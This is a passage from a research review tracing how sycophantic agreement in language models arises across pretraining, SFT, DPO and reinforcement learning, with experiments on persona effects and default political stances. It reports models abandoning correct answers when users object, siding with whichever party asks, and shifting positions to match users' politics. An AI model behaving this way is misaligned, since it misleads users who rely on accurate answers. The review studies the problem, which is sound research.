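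The habit of agreeing with stated opinions could still spread to guessed ones if a model represents both in the same way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* offers limited support for this, because it found that the same attention heads carried a stated opinion however the user phrased it. But the mechanism could differ with the form of influence. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreeing with users and praising them are separate behaviours inside a model, so training that strengthens one form of sycophancy need not strengthen the others. The models that Fu and colleagues found most responsive to identities tended to be the least responsive to opinions, which is the opposite of what a shared habit would produce.

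In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a simple statement of the user's opinion led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced learner changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. This only partly tests whether models adapt to their perceived audience, because a user's expertise doesn't indicate which answer they favour.

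Information about a user can still strengthen agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message containing a questionable claim. Across 14 models, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Because the users still stated their claims, the experiment tested the effect of adding a profile to a stated opinion, not the effect of a profile alone. A long conversation with a persona also increased agreement, even when a different persona made the claim, so some of the effect may come from the social setting rather than a guess about the user's views.

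Newer kinds of training data could make the step more direct. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared replies that could draw on a user's memories and chose the one they would rather receive, giving 821 usable judgements. Feedback from ChatGPT users with memory switched on could also link approval to stored facts about the person giving it. A reward model trained with that information could learn to prefer different positions for tenants and landlords without generalizing from stated opinions.

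### Pressures toward keeping a position

Post-training rewards other things besides approval. OpenAI also considers whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a source that describes a later reward signal aimed specifically at it. Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have also tuned their models against tests of political neutrality, after the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025. In accommodation theory's terms, these pressures should favour maintenance.

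Guidelines for raters can change what their ratings reward. When Stray and colleagues asked people whether a reply was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, balanced replies scored at most 2% lower than replies on the rater's own side. The fairness question nearly removed the reward for taking the rater's side, though it did not make raters prefer balance. Sharma and colleagues similarly added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that an automated preference model was scoring. The model then selected less sycophantic replies than it did without the request.

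General principles can have the opposite effect when someone turns them into scoring rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 desirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each rubric and with a counterpart that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with their counterparts. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, which is consistent with amplification. However, the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions.

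Character training rewards replies that fit a description of the assistant's traits, such as honesty or willingness to disagree. This should make the assistant's answers more consistent, but the formula for the trained policy suggests a limit. If training rewards support for the rent cap equally whoever asks, it multiplies the odds of support by the same factor for the tenant and the landlord. The assistant may then support the cap nearly every time for both, but the gap in log-odds between them stays the same.

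A reward for a steady position can therefore hide a model's sensitivity to its audience without reducing it, and the model's answers to different audiences could diverge again on a question where it is less sure. To reduce the sensitivity, training would have to push harder against the landlord's influence than against the tenant's, for example by comparing the answers to both and penalizing any difference in position, which a judge who sees one conversation at a time cannot do.

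## Agreement with the user from base model to released model

Before developers published checkpoints for every stage, researchers compared base models with post-trained ones from three companies. They reached three different conclusions about where agreement with the user comes from.

### Three early answers

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters after different amounts of RLHF, including none. In each question, written by a language model, a user gives a short biography and then asks for the model's view on philosophy, research on language processing, or politics. On philosophy and language processing, the user states an opinion on the question itself, but the political biographies can be less direct. In one, Tom Smith, a conservative hunter from Dallas who opposes abortion and supports lower taxes, asks how much white people benefit from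 advantages that Black people lack. He gives no opinion on that question, so his biography is an identity cue, although his other views leave little doubt about his answer.

Larger models agreed with users more often. Perez and colleagues interpreted their results as showing similar agreement at every amount of RLHF, including none. They thought the base models might have learned to agree from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. Later papers describe the effect of RLHF in different ways. Yao and colleagues write that it neither added nor removed agreement. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in one place that it increased agreement and in another that it only sometimes did.

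Wei and colleagues gave the same kinds of question to PaLM, a family of Google base models, and to Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised agreement with the user at every size, and by an average of 26.0 percentage points for the model with 8 billion parameters. Agreement also rose with size, by 19.8 points between the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. When the researchers removed the user biographies from the prompts, the models had no strong preference for the answers that would have matched them, so the biographies must have caused the agreement.

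Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example replies, so this increase did not require rewarding the model for winning approval. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples may not have distinguished a user's opinions from a user's instructions, so the model learned to follow both.

The researchers then used the same kind of training to reduce agreement. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented professor agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, and the correct reply depended only on whether the claim was true. The researchers left out claims that a model could not judge without the professor, because it could only have learned to guess on those. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed with users between 4.7 and 10.0 percentage points less often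 on the original questions. The reduction was largest for language processing questions, which looked most like the training examples, and smaller for politics and philosophy. The models may therefore have learned partly from the format.

In a 2023 replication that Yao and colleagues cite, OpenAI's base models were at most slightly sycophantic on the questions about language processing, and only some of the later instruction-tuned models clearly tended to agree with the user. The base model with 175 billion parameters chose the user's answer 54% of the time, or 57% when the prompt ended with Anthropic's own wording, compared with 50% expected by chance. These companies trained their base models on different text, so all three results could be correct.

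### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on counts of changed answers, which mix a claim's influence with the model's firmness. To separate the two, they use multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities of the model's own answer and the claimed one:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(claimed answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The gap is the lead in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removes. A flip occurs when the claimed answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. Suppose that a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think the answer is Sydney." These numbers are invented:

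| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra without the claim | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability of Sydney without the claim | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Gap without the claim | 1.10 | 4.55 |
| Push | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Gap with the claim | −0.40 | 3.05 |
| Answer with the claim | Sydney | Canberra |

The user's claim influences both models equally, but only the base model changes its answer, because post-training made the model more confident that the answer is Canberra. Post-training did not make the model more resistant to users, although a count of changed answers would suggest that it had.

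Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of 7 to 8 billion parameters: every stage of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, and the base and released versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama base. The questions came from four sets, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers presented each question alone and with 40 kinds of sentence claiming that a particular option was the answer. These sentences varied in who the speaker was, how reliable they were and how strongly they made the claim. The main results cover cases where a model answered a question correctly on its own and then saw it with a claim for a wrong answer.

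Post-training increased the lead of a model's preferred answer over its second choice by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four sets. Within a checkpoint, the distance the same claim pushed loosely and firmly held answers differed by a factor of two or three at most, while the leads differed much more. Post-trained models therefore switched answers less often than their base versions when a claim appeared with the question, though the claims did not push them less. Yao and colleagues report that De Marez and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in another comparison of instruction-tuned and base models: tuning mainly makes models hold their answers more firmly and does not reduce how far a claim pushes them.

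### Base models already rank their sources

Every base model gave some speakers more weight than others. For example, a claim from a professor swayed them more than the same claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues tested ten such pairs of sentences on each base model and its released version, using all four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same speaker in the pair had more influence before and after post-training.

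The order of the speakers therefore comes from pretraining, but much of the effect does not depend on a speaker. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no claim that B is correct, yet it moved models toward B by at least half as much as the professor's statement did, and by between a third and three quarters as much as the strongest sentence, in which the user insists on an answer. The priming account of accommodation predicts this, since it holds that a word becomes more likely in the reply simply because it has appeared.

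Subtracting the effect of a mention leaves the extra weight that a model gives to the speaker's opinion, and here the recipes differ:

- In the base models, the user's opinion or the professor's was worth about one unit of log-odds more than a mention, which multiplies the odds of the claimed answer by about 2.7.
- In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it was worth two to four units, which multiplies the odds by between 7 and 55.
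- Llama 3.1 Instruct and the final Tülu 3 stayed close to their shared base. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint briefly gave the professor no more weight than a mention.

Three of the recipes greatly increased the weight of the user's opinion. Yao and colleagues call deference to a claim in the prompt a pretraining property, which holds for the order of the speakers but not for this weight. The increase is easy to miss because the same training also increased the models' leads.

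The size of those leads may matter more for the rent cap than for an exam question. With no correct answer to recall, a model may favour one side only slightly, so an ordinary push would be enough to change its position. These experiments cannot confirm this, because they use only questions with right answers and record only a single letter. Model size does not seem to be their main limitation, since on MMLU the push and the increase in firmness held in larger Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters.

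### When the user objects

Yao and colleagues also sent a second message after the model answered. One version, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", gives no reason and no alternative answer. They divided each model's correct answers into fifths by firmness and counted how many the model changed in each fifth.

The three base models that could take this test mostly kept their answers. When answers are grouped into fifths by how firmly each model held them, the base models abandoned at most 20% of any group, except for Qwen2.5's loosest, and almost none of the firmest. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training adds this tendency to abandon answers, and that it is already present after SFT.

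The evidence on SFT in particular is thin. The OLMo 2 base model could not take the test, and the experiment had no SFT checkpoint for Qwen2.5 or Mistral, so the only comparison is between the Llama 3.1 base model and Tülu 3 after SFT. Tülu 3 gave up more answers after SFT than in its later versions, because DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final version. A base model might also keep its answer without resisting the user, simply by repeating the letter already in the conversation as it continues the text.

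Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. They chose B on only 12% to 52% when the same sentence appeared alongside the question. For most recipes, firmness did little to prevent switching. Every OLMo 2 checkpoint after the base switched on all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on about a quarter. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence should be harder to move when it is surer.

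The Llama base also switched on about half of its answers when the user named an alternative, so base models do not resist every kind of objection. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found something similar with stronger pressure. They tested SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face, along with OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Their users named a wrong answer and sometimes added claims of expertise, an argument or an invented citation. Under this pressure, the base models moved from a correct answer to a wrong one between 59% and 78% of the time. SFT lowered the overall rate in all three lines, but only because of mathematics:

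| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.6% | 37.0% | 66.1% | 86.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 76.8% | 46.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54.6% | 27.6% | 61.2% | 79.6% |

A model can check its answer to a school mathematics problem by working through it again, but it has less to check in a medical answer. If this explains the difference between the two subjects, SFT should affect answers to contested questions more as it does medical answers, since no calculation settles them. An average over both subjects would then be a poor guide to how SFT affects a model's positions.

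### Why studies blame different stages

Other studies compare stages too, and they blame different ones. Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how soon and how often 17 models gave way in longer conversations. Gupta and colleagues (2026) put suggested answers into prompts for base and instruction-tuned models from five families. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, followed OLMo 3 7B after SFT. The table draws on the summaries by Yao and colleagues and Huang and Cai as well as on Blank and colleagues' own results:

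| Study | Pressure on the model | Main result | Stage blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Repeated objections over several turns | Post-trained models give way more, while larger models and reasoning models resist better | Post-training |
| Gupta and colleagues | A suggested answer in the prompt | Base models seldom change their answers | Post-training, largely SFT in OLMo 2 |
| De Marez and colleagues | A suggested answer in the prompt | Tuning makes models firmer, with little effect on how far a claim moves them | No single stage |
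| Blank and colleagues | An objection to the model's own answer | The rate of agreement more than doubles between SFT and DPO | DPO |

Two of these results fit easily with the others. Hong and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both found that post-trained models yield more in conversations. Perez and colleagues found that base models agree with users, but this doesn't conflict, because the users in their study gave their views before the model had answered. De Marez and colleagues separated influence from firmness and reached much the same conclusion as Yao and colleagues.

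Gupta and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile. Yao and colleagues explain it by saying that counts of changed answers don't show the ranking of speakers that base models already have. But base models' answers are less firm, so an equal push should change them more often, as Yao and colleagues found. If Gupta's base models seldom changed their answers, either the suggestions must have pushed them less or the prompts must have differed in a way that mattered. Separating the gap from the push clarifies this disagreement but doesn't settle it.

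The distinction also doesn't settle how base models respond to a bare objection. Yao and colleagues report that another 2026 study, by Genadi and colleagues, found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time. Those models were smaller, but nobody has shown that size explains the difference.

The dispute over DPO is the sharpest because it concerns the same model. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement rate more than doubled between SFT and DPO, while Yang and colleagues measured a rise from 60.5% to 63.8% under rebuttals and from 79.6% to 81.8% on questions of opinion. The results still conflict in log-odds, where doubling a rate adds at least 0.69 and the rise under rebuttals adds only 0.14. Both groups tested the Instruct line, so the difference must come from the tests. A rate that doubles must start below 50%, so after SFT the model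 agreed less often on Blank and colleagues' test than on Yang and colleagues', which left more room for DPO to raise the rate.

### Agreement without approval

Even if DPO made OLMo 3 agree with users more, human approval may not be the reason. The preference data for the Instruct line combine pairs that GPT judged with "delta learning" pairs, in which a strong model wrote the chosen reply and a weak model wrote the rejected one. When Blank and colleagues ran DPO on each part separately, the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the original increase in agreement, while the delta learning pairs made the model more sycophantic than the original DPO checkpoint.

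The formula for DPO suggests why the writers of the replies could matter more than any judge. Suppose that one model writes every chosen reply and gives reply y the probability p_c(y), while another writes every rejected reply and gives it p_r(y). For two replies a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are

[p_c(a) p_r(b)] / [p_c(b) p_r(a)].

DPO fits its logistic formula best when the difference between the two replies' scores equals the logarithm of these odds. This happens when each reply's score is log [p_c(y) / p_r(y)] plus a constant. DPO defines the score as β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], so in the ideal case

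π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × [p_c(y) / p_r(y)]^(1/β).

Training therefore makes the model more like the writer of the chosen replies, in whatever ways that writer differs from the writer of the rejected ones. Suppose that a prompt allows only agreement or disagreement, and that the chosen writer agrees 40% of the time and the rejected writer 20%. The chosen writer's odds of agreeing are then about 2.7 times the rejected writer's. With β = 1, training would raise a model's agreement rate from 20% to 40%, even though no judge had expressed a preference for agreement.

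Blank and colleagues' data fit this pattern. They trained 15 models with DPO on replies from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of sycophancy strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. They also report that sycophancy transfers even when the training data is neutral. The formula cannot explain this by itself, because it describes replies to the training prompts and not how the change carries over to prompts where there is a user to agree with.

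This weakens the second prediction from accommodation theory, that preference optimization gives a model something like an approval motive. DPO can increase agreement without rewarding approval, just by training a model to copy the difference between two models. But those two models may have learned to agree from human approval. Yang and colleagues raise the same possibility about SFT, because developers often use preference-optimized models to write the example replies.

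### Moral verdicts

Huang and Cai's study is closer to questions of value. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines on 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict, using "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated an opinion, objected without giving one, or made a neutral remark. They subtracted the effect of the neutral remark to remove changes that would have happened without pressure.

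In most model lines, models already followed the user's opinion and abandoned their own verdicts when the user disagreed before any post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra share of verdicts that an opposing opinion overturned rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps after instruction data entered midtraining. K2-Horizon, a smaller model, changed its verdicts this way from its earliest public checkpoint. The first version of Apertus began to do so much more at SFT, when the share rose from 10 to 27 points. Between the base and released versions, the share typically changed by 11 points, rising in some lines and falling in others.

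These results conflict with Yao and colleagues' conclusion that base models rarely abandon an answer when the user objects. Several differences could explain this. Huang and Cai's models defended a verdict they had not chosen, so they may have abandoned it more readily. At the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, the model abandoned 46% of its verdicts after the neutral remark alone. The conversations also used plain speaker labels instead of a chat template, and OLMo 3's base model had seen instruction data.

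Training can also change which questions a model yields on while the average stays the same. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. On the peanut account, the opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's probability of abandoning its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, but raised that of Meta's model only from 0.49 to 0.60. Across the accounts, knowing where a base model yielded added little to predictions of where its descendants would yield, beyond what the models' behavior without pressure already showed. In lines with SFT, a model's SFT checkpoint predicted part of the pattern, and its DPO checkpoint predicted most of it.

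Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B to identify the fifth of questions on which the released model yielded most. The list from the DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from another model with the same base. Testing one model is therefore a poor way to find out which topics another model trained from the same base will yield on.

The accounts are about morality, but many are not contested the way rent caps are. Few people would defend giving peanuts to the allergic friend. The user also states an opinion or an objection in every condition that applies pressure, so the experiment does not test how a model responds to identity alone.

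### Political identity at every stage

Yang and colleagues tested whether models side with whoever asks, using pairs of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each pair, one post tells the story from the original poster's side and the other retells it from the other party's side. The final Tülu 3 told both parties that they were not at fault in 99.7% of pairs, compared with 76.3% for its base model. These results do not show which stage makes a model take the asker's side, because a model that answered "not at fault" to everyone would score 100% without responding to its audience, and Tülu 3 gave that answer on nearly every post in a separate test.

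The political questions by Perez and colleagues are a better test, and Yang and colleagues gave them to every checkpoint. Each model answered freely three times, and GPT-4o mini decided whether the answer sided with the user. The researchers dropped answers with no clear position. These are the shares that sided with the user:

| Model | Base | SFT | Preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
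| SmolLM3 3B | 69.8% | 92.3% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 62.8% | 70.1% | 75.2% | 93.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 66.6% | 86.9% | 90.8% | 93.1% |

A political lean alone cannot produce these numbers if liberal and conservative users ask the same questions equally often. A model that gave everyone the liberal answer would side with half of them. Let a_L be the share of answers that side with liberals, a_C the share that side with conservatives, and a the average of the two. The difference between how often liberals and conservatives receive the liberal answer is then

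a_L − (1 − a_C) = 2a − 1.

For OLMo 3, this difference would be about 26 percentage points in the base model and 86 in the final one. By this measure, all three base models already adapt their positions to the user's politics, and post-training makes them do it much more.

The increase happens at different stages in different model lines. In Tülu 3, most of it comes at SFT. SmolLM3 had already reached 96.8% after a midtraining stage on reasoning data, before SFT began. In OLMo 3, the largest increase comes after DPO, during reinforcement learning. A language model judges general chat in this stage, and its preferences could explain the rise, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

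They conclude that preference optimization plays a secondary role, partly because SFT checkpoints reached at least 85% of the final model's score on all their benchmarks. That comparison is misleading for questions with two sides, because a model that ignores the user scores 50%, not zero. On the political questions, OLMo 3 scored 20.1 points above 50% after SFT and 43.0 points above it at the end. SFT therefore accounts for less than half of its final tendency to side with the user, although this result doesn't point to DPO as the main cause.

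Firmness could explain part of the increase. Suppose that a base model's log-odds favour the user's answer by 0.5 on every question. Sampling from those odds, it would side with the user 62% of the time. Training that made all its preferences five times as strong would raise the log-odds to 2.5 and the rate of agreement to 92%, without changing which answer it preferred on any question. In Yao and colleagues' work, greater firmness hid a claim's influence by reducing the number of changed answers. Here it would have the opposite effect, because it would turn a slight preference for the user's answer into nearly constant agreement.

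The prompt format is another problem. On 300 questions drawn from all three subjects, Yang and colleagues also measured the probability of the letter for the user's answer, as a share of the combined probability of the two answer letters. It averaged 0.80 in both the base and final versions of OLMo 3. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 it rose by 0.11, about half the increase in agreement in their written answers. The base models' prompts included five worked examples in this test, which may have raised their scores. OLMo 3's final version put only a third of its probability on the two letters, so the measurement may not reflect what it would write.

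Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. On average, preference data activated it about as strongly as SFT data in SmolLM3, more strongly in OLMo 3, and less strongly in Tülu 3. But SFT supplied 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four datasets with the strongest activation for each model came from SFT.

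This is weak evidence that those datasets teach agreement. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of mathematics problems about invented people, such as the cost of Mr. Johnson's trip to the pool with his children. The direction may therefore respond partly to descriptions of people, which also appear in the biographies used to find it. Counting examples also compares the stages poorly, because SFT trains the model to imitate each reply, while DPO trains it on the difference between two replies. In all three lines, the chosen replies activated the direction more than the rejected ones did.

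Many of the biographies in the political questions describe the user's politics in detail. This makes the user's likely answer much easier to guess than when a landlord mentions owning four flats and asks about rent caps. A stronger response to the biographies after post-training could mean that the model defers more to users, or that it has become better at working out what a conservative or a liberal would choose.

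## Persona effects and default values across training stages

Assigning the identity to the model instead of the user helps separate these two explanations. A model told to answer as a conservative has no conservative user to defer to, so its answer depends on what it has learned about conservatives and how strongly it adopts the persona. Zhou and colleagues used assigned personas to compare seven pairs of open base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

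### Changing one attribute

Each prompt contains one statement about a person, such as "You accept moderate risk", followed by a question with two possible answers. Some questions are about opinions, such as whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Others involve a choice between two activities or a judgement of someone's behaviour. The persona effect is the difference in the log-odds of one answer over the other between two personas that differ in one attribute.

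Zhou and colleagues measured these effects for 57 attributes, including age, religion, occupation and hobbies. After post-training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the model pair. In OLMo 3, SFT increased the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it reduced the effect of gender on all three question types. The experiment does not identify the cause.

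### Uneven changes at SFT, more uniform ones at DPO

The simplest account of training is that it multiplies every persona effect by the same number g. If x is an effect before a training stage, the predicted effect afterwards is gx. Zhou and colleagues compared the squared error of this prediction with the error of predicting no change at all. The table shows how much error remained:

| Model line | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
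|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 64% | 22% |

A single multiplier therefore describes DPO's changes much better than SFT's. Small changes are easier to approximate this way, but size cannot explain the difference in OLMo 3, where both stages changed the effects by similar total amounts. DPO made OLMo 3's effects 1.8 times as large on average. The final reinforcement learning stage hardly changed the effects in any of the three model lines.

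Increased firmness does not fully explain DPO's effect. If DPO only made a model firmer, without teaching it anything new about any group, we would expect uniform scaling, but between a fifth and a third of the error remains after scaling.

SFT was more selective, but in ways that are hard to predict. Giving each combination of attribute and question type its own multiplier improved predictions on 45 new questions in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was statistically reliable only in OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5. In OLMo 3, the separate multipliers reduced the typical error in log-odds from 1.054 to 1.010.

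Although Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, knowing which attributes post-training amplified in one did not clearly improve predictions for the other, compared with applying a single multiplier to all attributes. Researchers who want to know which identities a new model responds to most will therefore have to test that model.

Training on tasks with checkable answers may make personas matter less. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh et al., 2026) measured how much 16 assigned personas changed models' accuracy in mathematics by dividing accuracy under the worst persona by accuracy under the best. A score of 1 means the persona made no difference. In a comparison of training methods on one model, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised the score from 0.619 to 0.675 on the harder of two problem sets. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it more, to 0.805, but also made the model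 less accurate.

Both methods also made the model worse at staying in character in a role-playing test. These results may not extend to contested questions, because in mathematics a model can ignore the persona and still answer correctly.

### Stronger effects did not mean a closer match to real people

A model can respond strongly to a persona and still misrepresent the people that persona describes. Zhou and colleagues tested this with survey data that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* In all eight model lines tested, the post-trained model responded more strongly to the assigned group than its base version did. Yet in six lines, the base model's answers were clearly closer to those of the real groups. The post-trained version was closer in Qwen3.5, and the result for Mistral was inconclusive.

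Overconfidence explains most of this. In the following invented example, both models know which group is more likely to agree with a statement:

| | Younger people who agree | Older people who agree | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Base model | 55% | 45% | 0.40 |
| Post-trained model | 95% | 5% | 5.89 |

The measure of fit is cross-entropy,

−h log p − (1 − h) log(1 − p),

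where h is the share of the real group that agrees and p is the model's probability of agreeing. Lower is better. The base model scores 0.68 and the post-trained model 1.23, which is worse than the 0.69 that a coin toss would score. The post-trained model treats a modest majority as near unanimity.

Dividing all the post-trained model's log-odds by 7.3 would make it match the survey exactly. Zhou and colleagues made the same kind of correction, using the survey answers to choose one divisor for each checkpoint. Before the correction, choosing the more responsive checkpoint over the one that best matched people increased cross-entropy by as much as 1.41. After the correction, the increase was at most 0.005.

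The correction cannot help when a model gets the direction of a difference between groups wrong. Zhou and colleagues found 141 differences between groups in one half of the survey respondents, and 95% of them had the same direction in the other half. Post-trained models got the direction right 57% to 70% of the time and base models 54% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only Llama 3.1 clearly improved with post-training, from 54% to 70%.

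This counts against the idea that models side with users more after post-training because they have become better at working out what different groups think. The evidence is only indirect, because the groups in this test differed in religious attendance, marital status, volunteering and whether they lived in a metropolitan area, and models may know more about how liberals and conservatives differ.

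### From an assigned persona to a user

All these personas are roles assigned to the model, not descriptions of its user, so the results show how readily a model's values can shift but not whether they shift toward those of the person asking.

The two tendencies may develop at different stages. In OLMo 3, Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects barely changed during the final reinforcement learning stage, while Yang and colleagues found that political answers siding with the user rose most during that stage. Answer format could explain part of this difference, because Zhou and colleagues used forced choices and the rise appeared in free-text answers.

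Persona effects also depend on how the prompt presents the persona. In all six post-trained models tested, rewording the prompt changed which attributes had the largest effects, so the original measurements no longer gave the best predictions. Replacing "You own four flats" with a user's statement, "I own four flats," is a bigger change because it also changes whose opinion the model should give.

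When Zhou and colleagues placed a single statement inside a full personal profile, its effect in base models fell to 2–10% of its original size. If the same is true of details about users, short test prompts will overestimate the effect of a detail mentioned once in a long conversation.

### Whose opinions a model expresses by default

A model also has a default stance, the position it takes when the prompt says nothing about the user and assigns no persona. Santurkar and colleagues compared the default answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 survey questions. For a question with N ordered options, their similarity score is

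1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's spread of answers and the group's. A score of 1 means that the two are identical.

The base models' answers were generally closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people, groups that resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models, so feedback training does not always have this effect.

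The scores also show that becoming relatively more liberal did not mean matching liberals better:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The RLHF model was less similar to all three groups, but the drop was smallest for liberals. It usually assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single option, while real liberals disagree with one another. For example, it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. Zhou and colleagues found the same overconfidence in newer models.

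Santurkar and colleagues also prompted the models to answer as members of 22 groups. Most models then matched the groups somewhat better, but they still represented some groups better than others. A persona can therefore change a model's answers without removing its default bias.

### SFT data and the default stance

Santurkar and colleagues compared only finished models, but Bhatia and colleagues trained their own, so they could follow the models' default stance during training. They started from four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. They measured drift, the change in the average probability that an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on a topic.

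SFT changed the models' stances early, and the direction depended on the data. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of the change came within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and replies, neutrality barely changed, but the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

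The contents of the datasets may explain this. In WildChat, 72% of the examples related to the 11 topics were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% supported the topic. Developers use both datasets to teach general instruction-following, so a model can acquire a political default that nobody chose.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with three preference optimization methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO is a standard algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting version of the model as a reference. They used two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that this stage causes little or no drift. This fits the abortion results, where no probability changed by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback. It fits the climate change results less well, since support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

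Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected replies in these datasets usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style. To test it, they had a language model write one reply supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained models to prefer the supporting replies, or the opposing ones. The table shows the change in the probability of supporting immigration:

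| Method | UltraFeedback | Pairs with a wide value gap, support preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| SimPO | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The wider gap between preferred and rejected replies affected DPO much more than PPO or SimPO. When the preferred replies opposed immigration, DPO only partly shifted the model toward opposition, because SFT had left it with a low probability of taking that stance. The lack of contrast in ordinary preference data may explain why DPO leaves stances unchanged, but it cannot be the only limit on PPO and SimPO.

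In theory, PPO and DPO should produce the same model given equivalent rewards and penalties, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran them. Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO shifted the model's stances more when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. SimPO largely stops adjusting the model once the chosen reply leads the rejected one by a fixed margin.

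*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) covers a different kind of sensitivity, but it supports the broader point that the effect of DPO depends on how its chosen and rejected examples differ. The study examined when models use a passage supplied with a question. SFT made them rely more on passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO reversed this in one model but strengthened the preference for similar wording in another, whose chosen and rejected examples differed more on that feature.

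### Default stance and movability

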